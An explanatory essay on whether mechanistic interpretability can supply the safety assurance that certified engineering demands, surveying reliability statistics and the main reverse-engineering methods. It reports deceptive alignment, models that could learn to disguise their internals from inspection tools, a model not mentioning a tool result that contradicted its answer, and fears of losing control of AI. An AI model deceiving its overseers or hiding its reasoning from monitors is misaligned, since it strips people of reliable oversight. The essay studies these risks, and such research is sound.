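# Can mechanistic interpretability supply the safety assurance that deep learning lacks?

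## What does safety certification ask for that trained networks lack?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by identifying its internal parts and their causal roles. Neural networks are the programs behind present-day chatbots, machine translation and image recognition. Instead of writing a network's rules by hand, developers use a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the program performs well, and they cannot explain how the result works. Many researchers in the field hope that explaining these programs will make them safer. But engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants have a demanding standard for safety, and whether understanding a network's internals could ever meet it depends on what those engineers require.

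### Assurance and certification

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In certification, an authority examines the evidence and formally permits that use. An aviation regulator, for example, certifies a new type of aircraft before airlines may carry passengers in it. In some industries the developer presents the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

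Part of the evidence for safety certification comes from testing, in which engineers run the system and count its failures. The rest comes from knowledge of the design. For example, a structural engineer who knows a bridge's geometry and the strength of its steel can calculate what load it will bear without testing it to collapse. Design-level understanding means knowing how a system's parts produce its behaviour well enough to predict that behaviour on untested inputs.

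How much confidence regulators want depends on how much harm a failure would cause. For civil transport aircraft, the most frequently quoted requirement is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. They did not think the requirement unreasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

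### How much testing can show

Suppose that a system fails on each trial with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p would make a clean record unlikely, so a clean record counts against a large p. By convention, statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the value of p for which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

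(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore p ≈ 3/n.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so n trials without a failure put the failure probability below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Three hundred such trials put it below about 1%. If each hour of operation counts as a trial, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. A single unit running day and night would need about 340,000 years.

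*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion by a slightly different route. It took a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one unit until it first failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing ten thousand units in parallel would still take 114 years, and the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten.

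Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to work out how much a system's operating record should change an observer's initial belief about its reliability. If the observer starts with no opinion and sees the system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). The system therefore has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours, so the observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

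One way to try to get round this is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment and estimated that the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing to appear. Another way is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each failed once in a million inputs, and did so independently, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini give one reason this can happen even when programmers are careful. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version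 fails on an input, the next is more likely to fail on it too.

These calculations also all assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. If they do not, even a very long test record without failures bounds only the failure rate on inputs like those tested.

### What knowledge of the design adds

If testing cannot provide all the evidence that a system is safe, some of it has to come from elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that for an observer to believe, after only a thousand hours of testing, that a system has even odds of running a million hours without failure, the observer must essentially believe this before testing starts. They insist that such a belief needs a scientific foundation, and they examined possible grounds for it. Engineers trust a new product more when they have built it using well-tested methods based on well-understood theory,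 when it differs only a little from a trusted predecessor, and when it is simple.

Each of these helps less for software than one would hope. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion of it should still allow a one in twelve chance that the eleventh product will fall short. Mathematical proof does better because it can show that a program matches its specification for every input, but it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no existing method could validate such extreme levels of dependability in systems that rely on complex software.

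Aviation regulators dealt with this by treating software separately, and the one-in-a-billion figure excludes software faults. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the guidance for airborne software, which offers no method of predicting software reliability from development metrics because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Instead, the developer links each requirement, such as "the landing gear must not retract while the aircraft is on the ground", to a part of the design, then to particular lines of code and the tests that check them. An assessor can follow these links in both directions. The developer also measures whether the tests have exercised all the code, and must account for any code that serves no requirement.

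This is much less than a quantitative guarantee, which would be a proven numerical bound on how often, or under what conditions, the system can fail. Littlewood and Strigini objected to the exemption, arguing that it makes little sense to put a number on every risk in an aircraft except the one from its software. Still, the trail gives assessors reasons to expect correct behaviour in situations that nobody has tested.

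### What a trained network is

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. It receives a picture or a sentence as a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies these numbers by its own set of numbers, called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing a negative result with zero. The results, called activations, pass to the next layer, which does the same, and so on to the output. The weights stay fixed once training is over, while the activations change with every input.

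Training sets the weights, which typically start out random. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It then repeats this with more examples. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), a submission to the US Senate, the computer scientist put the number of these small adjustments in the quintillions. A language model is a network that has learned to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in very large amounts of text, usually with further training to make it follow instructions. The largest have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

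Developers choose a network's architecture, its training examples and the measure of error, but not the method the trained network uses to solve its task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

An assessor cannot trace a safety requirement to a specific part of a trained network. The code that runs the network is short and repetitive, so a handful of inputs will exercise nearly all of it. The usual measure of test coverage is therefore close to perfect but almost useless as evidence, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights. If an assessor asks which part of a language model implements the rule that it must not help a poisoner, the developer cannot identify one. The developer also cannot explain what any given weight is for. Having a trusted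 earlier version doesn't help much either, because retraining can change every weight at once.

Regulators are still working out what to ask for in its place. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, the rules would apply to systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and that learn from data with or without labels. EASA left generative AI, which includes language models, for later. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the comment period had closed in March and EASA had not yet responded to the comments. EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.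 In June 2026 it also released a broader technical paper for comment, which covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and advanced automation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024 that laid out principles and planned work but set no certification requirements.

### The critics' argument

Russell, a professor at Berkeley with more than 40 years in AI research, is among the best-known critics who hold that this gap disqualifies deep learning, the training of large many-layered networks, for the most dangerous uses. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

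1. Where a failure could be catastrophic, developers should show that it is very unlikely before they release the system.
2. Testing alone cannot show this.
3. The missing confidence has to come from knowledge of how the system works.
4. Nobody has such knowledge of large trained networks.
5. At present, therefore, nobody can show that these networks are safe enough for such uses.

The demand that developers carry the burden of proof is a judgment about policy. Russell told the Senate that they should "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe", as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants must. According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on a Guardian article by Russell, he has since called for the risk of losing control of superintelligent systems to be about one in 100 million per year, and contrasts this with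 the one in ten or one in five that some heads of AI companies estimate. Few uses of a language model need a limit that strict. Littlewood and Strigini themselves suggested that a moderately dependable machine might reduce the overall risk in robotic surgery, because human surgeons fail quite often too.

The claim about testing rests on Butler and Finelli's 1993 results and needs some adjustment for language models. Butler and Finelli allowed that a system may be testable if it receives inputs rarely and testers can run it very fast. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the million years of testing they calculated would fall to 16 days. A language model can answer enormous numbers of test questions in parallel, so 3 billion trials would be expensive but not unreasonable. It is harder to judge every answer, whether by person or program, and to make the trials represent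 real use. Users will keep inventing new requests, some meant to make the model misbehave, and an agent working for days on a task can reach situations that no test set contains. Barez and colleagues add that behavioural safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims. If a model might be deceptive in this way, even a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence that it is safe.

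The limits of testing are a weaker argument for requiring understanding than they appear. Ordinary software has never been demonstrated to meet the one-in-a-billion standard either. Assessors accept other evidence in its place, and trained networks lack that evidence. Engineers can also sometimes use a component they do not understand by surrounding it with simple mechanisms that keep its failures harmless. This works best where a safe fallback exists, and is much harder for a general-purpose system that writes and runs its own code.

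In his Senate statement, Russell calls trained networks black boxes because "their internals are largely impossible to understand", even though anyone with the weights can inspect them. He contrasts them with earlier AI, whose designers broke a task into parts, worked out each part mathematically and could usually predict what a change would do. In a talk the following year, Russell (2024), in *AI*, said that the companies had chosen "a technology direction about which it's impossible to make high confidence statements". He compared them to an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers. In the analogy, the regulator sees that the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the sea, and asks for proof of safety. The breeders have no proof because they never designed the birds, so they lobby to abolish the rule.

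Russell asks for proofs that a system will not cross certain clear lines, such as copying itself without permission or breaking into other computers, because he considers "safe" too vague to prove. Even these narrow proofs would need an exact account of what the system can do. He expects to get one by building AI differently, from well-understood components combined in well-understood ways, so that engineers can analyse the whole as they would an aircraft or a power plant. Interpretability researchers dispute the need to start again because they think research can remove the ignorance in the fourth premise.

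## How is reverse-engineering supposed to supply it?

Interpretability researchers propose that developers keep training networks as they do now, and that researchers then supply the missing design knowledge by working out how each trained network functions. This "within-paradigm" reply to the critics keeps deep learning, whereas Russell would replace it.

If the plan succeeded completely, an assessor could again trace requirements to the mechanisms that implement them, much as assessors trace requirements to code in airborne software. For example, the developer could identify the mechanism that stops a language model from helping a poisoner, describe how it works and predict which requests would get past it.

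*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse-engineering into three steps. Researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test these proposals. Sharkey and colleagues count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, sets the higher aim of specifying the network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program).

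Researchers have unusually good access to the networks they study. They know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment with identical results, and can change any number inside the network to see what happens (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*).

### What has to be true for this to work

The plan depends on four premises:

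1. Trained networks contain mechanisms that people can state.
2. Researchers can find these mechanisms nearly completely, even in the largest models.
3. Researchers can show that their descriptions are faithful, meaning that they match the computation the network performs, on rare and hostile inputs as well as ordinary ones.
4. Claims strong enough for assurance follow from the descriptions.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain explanations that researchers can extract. A network that does well on examples it never saw in training must have picked up some regularity in the data, and a regularity can be described more briefly than the data. Recording the position of an ideal pendulum over an hour takes thousands of measurements, but one equation and a starting point reproduce them all. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic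 of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only after reverse-engineering the network.

People may not be able to understand every regularity that a network finds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call ideas that a network relies on but nobody could translate into human terms "alien concepts". They argue that interpretability can succeed only if few such concepts matter to a network's behaviour. They give no argument that this is so, and they advise researchers to reconsider their direction if it turns out to be false. A description of a network could also be too long to understand. If a network has hundreds of billions of weights, a description a thousand times shorter would still have hundreds of millions of items.

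In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests two ways to cope with this scale. The first relies on the fact that features, the properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents internally, often come in families. An image network may have detectors for one shape at many different angles, and a language model may have features that each respond to a particular word fragment in a particular language. Researchers who understand a family don't need to study every member. The second is to have AI systems do the analysis, but researchers would then need a reason to trust those systems. Olah worried that many ways round this problem would make interpretability likely to fail in the same cases as other safety methods.

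It is hard to show that a description is faithful, because an explanation can reproduce a network's outputs without matching its workings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness, and explanatory faithfulness requires the intermediate steps to match as well. Two programs can agree on every sum anyone has tried and disagree on the next one, but matching steps give a reason to expect the agreement to continue on untested inputs. Even explanatory faithfulness, as they define it, holds only for a given distribution of data, and a user who wants a model to misbehave will look for inputs outside it.

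Even a faithful description may not support the claim an assessor needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a critical system may need a very precise one. Mechanistic explanations also cover only the network. In use, a model may call other software, run many times or work with other models, so a full account of the network might not predict what the whole system does.

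### Three strengths of conclusion

How much the four premises must establish depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The most demanding conclusion is a proven bound, such as a proof that a network never gives a certain output for any input in a defined set. For a small enough network, engineers can get one without understanding how the network works. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how to run a network on every point of an input space divided into discrete steps, compare each output with the correct answer, and store a correction wherever the two differ. Language models have too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of only ten fragments. A proof would have to cover very many inputs at once by reasoning about the mechanisms that handle them, which is the reason to reverse-engineer the network first.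 Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that the understanding needed for such proofs about large, general systems was well beyond the field's methods.

A more modest conclusion is an estimate of failure probability, supported by reasons but not proven. Suppose researchers find that a model misbehaves only when two internal conditions occur together, and that each occurs in one conversation in 100,000. If the conditions are independent, the model misbehaves about once in 10 billion conversations, too rarely to show up in most testing. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which failed when Knight and Leveson tested their 27 versions of one program.

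The least demanding conclusion is that interpretability can add evidence to a safety case, alongside tests and monitoring. For example, auditors might search a model's activations for signs of deception and find none. Sharkey and colleagues think such checks are probably feasible already, because even a crude detector can help. A detector that cannot distinguish a model that recognises deception from one that engages in it will raise false alarms, but it can still catch the deception. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want mechanistic evidence for audits, certification and insurance. They also want developers to design networks for inspection from the start, which takes them part of the way towards Russell's position.

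Russell would accept only a proven bound. But aviation regulators already accept software without requiring a failure rate for it, so interpretability research could bring trained networks closer to the regulators' standard even if it never produced a proof.

### An MRI for AI

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal of interpretability to a highly accurate MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Developers would scan a model for problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users trick it into breaking its rules. They would then retrain it and scan it again, as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI for AI within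 five to ten years, but he feared that extremely powerful systems would arrive first.

Detecting most problems would fall well short of a proven bound. A clean medical scan makes a disease less likely but doesn't rule it out, and Amodei's target likewise allows for some missed problems. He wrote that better interpretability could help bound the range of possible errors, but he did not explain how a scan would do this. He also thought it too early for governments to require scans, since it was unclear what companies should have to do by law.

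The case for inspecting a model's internals is strongest when the model might be deceptive. Amodei compared relying on such a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. To pass a test deceptively, a model would have to work out what the testers want while keeping track of its own aims, and this computation would have to happen somewhere in its activations. Training usually rewards only outputs, so it puts much less pressure on a model to disguise its internal computation than its outputs. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this makes inspection as reliable as the argument suggests.

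The advantage would also disappear if developers trained models to pass the inspection. Amodei recommended that they treat it like a hidden exam. They should be very reluctant to train a production model directly on what interpretability tools find in it, and should not consult the results too often when deciding how to change the training. Otherwise the model might learn to make its internals look safe as well.

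Amodei made a broader claim in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which thezvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that interpretability is uniquely valuable because knowing how a model works lets one deduce, in principle, what it might do in situations nobody can test directly. This is the design-level understanding that critics say deep learning lacks. thezvi agreed that interpretability is useful but warned that people may come to think they know more than they do.

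### Checking every feature

Olah hoped eventually to support claims as strong as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every input, including the worst, whereas machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on typical inputs. He proposed listing all of a network's features and using the list to reason about everything the network could do. He saw the main obstacle as superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. Researchers would have to separate the features before listing them. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "enumerative safety" for the possibility of ruling out dangerous behaviour by going through all of a network's components.

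A list of features helps because it has far fewer entries than the situations it covers. Three hundred features that are each on or off can combine in about 10⁹⁰ ways, far more than anyone could test, but an inspector would have only 300 features to examine.

Sharkey and colleagues give a fairly modest example. If a complete inventory of a network's components contained nothing related to biological weapons, researchers could predict that the model probably couldn't teach anyone to make them, even with basic descriptions of the components. Researchers would need much better methods for dividing up the network and describing its parts to claim that no mechanism would make the model deliberately misbehave in any way.

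Neither claim holds if the list has gaps. Harmless features may also combine to do harm. For example, a model with no feature for nerve agents might work out a recipe from general chemistry. To rule this out, researchers would have to understand the network's circuits, which are groups of connected components or features that carry out an identifiable part of its computation. Olah wrote that statements about small enough circuits become questions of mathematical reasoning. He thought that with enough effort, researchers might break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits, much as one can reduce a computer program to machine instructions. But he called the idea of covering all of a model's behaviour through its features "vague" and "highly speculative".

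### Debugging within limits

A 2026 proposal for the field's ultimate goal is that engineers should be able to debug a network much as programmers debug software. When a model misbehaved, they would trace the failure to a particular mechanism and alter it. They would then prove that the change removes the fault and preserves the desired behaviour for every input in a bounded domain (a precisely defined set of inputs), rather than for every possible input.

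The proofs would come from formal methods, including automated solvers that search the whole domain for a counterexample instead of sampling from it. If the network could still reach the bad output by another route, the solver would find an input that triggers it. Engineers might prove that one pathway cannot bypass a safeguard unless a certain feature is active, or they might extract part of the network as code and verify the code. The proposal compares this to web browsers, where nobody can prove that a browser will never crash, but engineers can prove that specific routines in it are free of memory errors.

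This approach could yield proven bounds, but only inside the chosen domain. If engineers control everything that reaches the network, as they might when it reads a fixed set of instruments, the domain could include every input the network will ever receive. But people can type anything into a chatbot, and a proof about one set of prompts does not cover prompts outside it. According to the proposal, no foreseeable technique could prove in general that a leading language model will never produce harmful output, so claims like "a model will never lie" could not be proven either.

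## How are trained networks reverse-engineered?

Researchers who want to break a network into parts first have to decide what the parts are. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so most of the field's methods look for better parts than the units and layers the network's designers gave it. The other methods are experiments that test what a part does.

### Inside a transformer

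Almost all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. At first, this list encodes little more than the token's identity. Each layer adds information to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token that could come next.

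The layers come in blocks of two. An attention layer moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network in its own right, then processes each token separately. If h is the residual stream as it enters a block, the update has the following form, which Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use to describe most model families:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

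h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, describes how a model processes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Attention combines "Michael" with "Jordan" at the second token, and the MLPs there look up stored facts about him, including basketball and Chicago, before the model has reached the word "sport". Later attention layers carry "basketball" to the end of the sentence, where it is used to predict the next word. This works because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than replacing it, so what one layer writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

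### Features as directions

Anyone with the weights can print out the residual stream, but its individual numbers mean very little. Most researchers work on the hypothesis that features correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. One piece of evidence is that early language networks represented words in such a way that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen", as if one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write an activation as a sum over features, where feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ:

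h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

To read off a feature, one multiplies the matching entries of wᵢ and h and adds the results, which gives the inner product wᵢ · h. If the directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, this equals exactly xᵢ. A unit in the next layer computes the same kind of sum, so it can pick out a feature in one step. Elhage and colleagues think this is why networks would use directions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation at best.

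A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. Superposition uses these extra directions.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example has three features and two dimensions. Give each feature an arrow of length one, with 120 degrees between each pair:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

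Each pair has an inner product of −½, so reading feature 1 also picks up the other two:

w₁ · h = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. The two negative readings are interference, and a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero removes them. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network detects both at half their true strength. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were present.

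Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more will coincide in about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with only rare errors. Elhage and colleagues observed this tradeoff when they trained small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers cautioned that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

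Superposition would explain why single units are so hard to interpret. In the three-arrow example, the second unit's activation is (√3/2)(x₂ − x₃), so it rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3, and no unit belongs to feature 2 alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. But training doesn't necessarily produce those cleaner directions. Nerve agents seldom come up in ordinary text, so a model may well store that feature in superposition even though it matters for safety.

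### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to undo superposition by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two steps:

f = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and the function φ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from those that remain. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers collect activations from a large amount of text and train the SAE to minimise

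‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises using many features. The number λ sets the balance between them. Some versions drop the penalty and simply keep the k largest strengths.

The three arrows add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. Reconstruction alone therefore cannot distinguish strengths of (1, 0, 0) from (3, 2, 2), and the sparsity penalty selects (1, 0, 0). That choice is probably right here, since the features are rare, but it rests on the assumption that the network uses the shortest description. If the true strengths were (3, 2, 2), an SAE would still report only feature 1.

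A trained SAE identifies each feature only by a number and a direction. To label a feature, researchers gather the passages that activate it most strongly and have a language model summarise what the passages have in common. The label is therefore a guess about what activates the feature. It may not fit the weaker activations, and it doesn't describe how the feature affects the output.

If SAEs worked perfectly, they would supply the full list of features that Olah's plan to check every feature requires, but they would not explain how the network computes or uses each one.

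### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders fill part of this gap. A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE, but it is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore stands in for the computation itself, whereas an SAE describes the result of a computation in terms of features. Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which determines what activates it, and an output direction, which it adds to the residual stream. Researchers can compare one feature's output direction with another's input direction to work out which features drive which. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers, so one feature can replace many near-copies.

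Researchers replace every MLP with a transcoder to get a more readable network, called the replacement model. To explain the answer to one prompt, they run the original model, record where each attention layer moved information from, and hold those patterns fixed in the replacement model. They also add a correction wherever a transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, so that both models give the same answer. With the attention patterns and corrections fixed, the contribution of feature A to feature B is A's strength multiplied by a constant, and researchers can draw it as an arrow from A to B. They then remove the weak arrows to get an attribution graph, which traces the answer back through intermediate features to the words of the prompt.

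Researchers can build a similar graph from SAE features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this for a puzzling answer from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It had worked out the answer before it ran the code. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 on the tool's output.

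An attribution graph describes how a model handles one prompt, much as a debugger's trace records one run of a program. The model may reach the same answer by a different route on another prompt. Because researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Its arrows can mislead too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an attention layer already gives nearly all its weight to one token, small changes to its input have almost no effect, so a method based on small changes underestimates the effect of removing that input. Ladner and Althoff add that correcting the replacement model separately for each prompt partly defeats the purpose of reproducing the original model's mechanism.

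### Probes and interventions

The simplest way to find out whether a model represents something is to train a linear probe. To build a probe for false statements, researchers collect the model's activations h on statements they have labelled true or false, then fit a direction w and an offset b so that w · h + b is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. Running the probe takes one inner product, which is little enough compute for it to be used as a monitor. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build an extensive catalogue of the information in language networks' activations.

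Probes show that information is present, but the model may not be using it. They also find only what researchers thought to look for and could label. To learn whether an activation matters, researchers have to change it and see what happens to the output.

In ablation, researchers remove part of a network's computation and observe what changes. To remove a feature whose direction is the unit vector v from the residual stream, they replace the activation vector h with h − (v · h)v. If the model then fails at a task, either it needed the feature on that input or the change pushed its activations into a state that never occurs in normal use and broke something unrelated. If the model's performance doesn't change, the feature may still matter, because another part of the network may have done the same job.

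Activation patching replaces one of a model's activations and checks how the output changes. Suppose researchers run a model on "The capital of France is" and "The capital of China is", and copy one activation from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from Paris to Beijing, that activation carries the identity of the country. Repeating this at every layer and token shows where the information is at each stage, though not how the model computed it. Some researchers use zero or an average activation as the replacement instead, which can give different results about which parts matter.

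Steering adds a direction v to the residual stream, replacing the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If adding a supposed "deception" direction makes a model lie, the direction can cause lying, but the model may not use it when it lies without steering. Strong steering may also just make certain words more likely.

These interventions provide causal evidence about a part's role, which any design-level account needs, but only for the inputs that researchers try.

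### Taking apart the weights

These methods all analyze activations. Parameter decomposition instead tries to split the weights, which are what a developer releases, into pieces that each perform one function.

Bushnaq and colleagues write each table of weights W as a sum of very simple tables plus a small remainder Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

A piece uᵢvᵢᵀ measures how much of direction vᵢ the input contains and adds that amount of direction uᵢ to the output. If the input contains none of vᵢ, the piece adds nothing to the output. There can be more pieces than W has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

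There are infinitely many ways to write W as such a sum, so training has to select a useful one. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. An auxiliary network estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. The training procedure then weakens or removes the pieces rated unimportant and penalises the decomposition if the model's output changes. Another penalty discourages pieces that matter on many inputs, since they may combine several functions.

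It matters which pieces are removed together. Two pieces might push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing even though each matters alone. One could also invent a separate set of weights for every example in the data and declare all the others irrelevant to it, which would reproduce the model's answers perfectly but reveal nothing about how it works. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the output stay largely unchanged when any combination of unimportant pieces is removed. Since nobody can test every combination, their procedure searches for the ones that change the output most and trains against those.

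The researchers applied this decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. It used about 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. In one attention layer, two pieces together detect "it" followed by a form of the verb "to be". Because the pieces are parts of the weights, the researchers could also edit the model by hand. They changed which emoticons it predicted by altering one piece.

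This method comes closest to linking a requirement to the part of the system that implements it, as assessors of airborne software do. If it worked on a large model, a developer could explain what a given weight is for. But Bushnaq and colleagues have not yet explained how the pieces interact inside the MLPs, and a longer search still finds combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal ruins the output.

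The method also takes a lot of computation. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce this by decomposing only what the model uses on inputs of interest and leaving everything else in one large piece. They extracted the part of a four-block model that handles CSS, the code that styles web pages, with about 7% of the computation the full decomposition took. In a 12-block model, they removed and rewired memorised passages with negligible effects on other text.

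### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, published in May 2026, describe activations in ordinary sentences. As with an SAE, the aim is to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed form is a piece of text. One copy of the language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a short description z. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor R, reads the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

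‖h − R(z)‖²

so a description scores well if it contains what the reconstructor needs.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text degenerated into gibberish even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues dealt with this by first training both copies on another model's summaries of text snippets. Further training, which rewarded the verbaliser for accurate reconstructions, raised the share of the activations' variance that the reconstructions captured from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8. To check for a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the information seems to lie mostly in the text's ordinary meaning.

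They also used the descriptions for steering. In one test, the model had to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the results to the model's residual stream. About half the time, the model ended the poem with "mouse" or "house". The edit might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so they tried another case. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. After the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered accordingly, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

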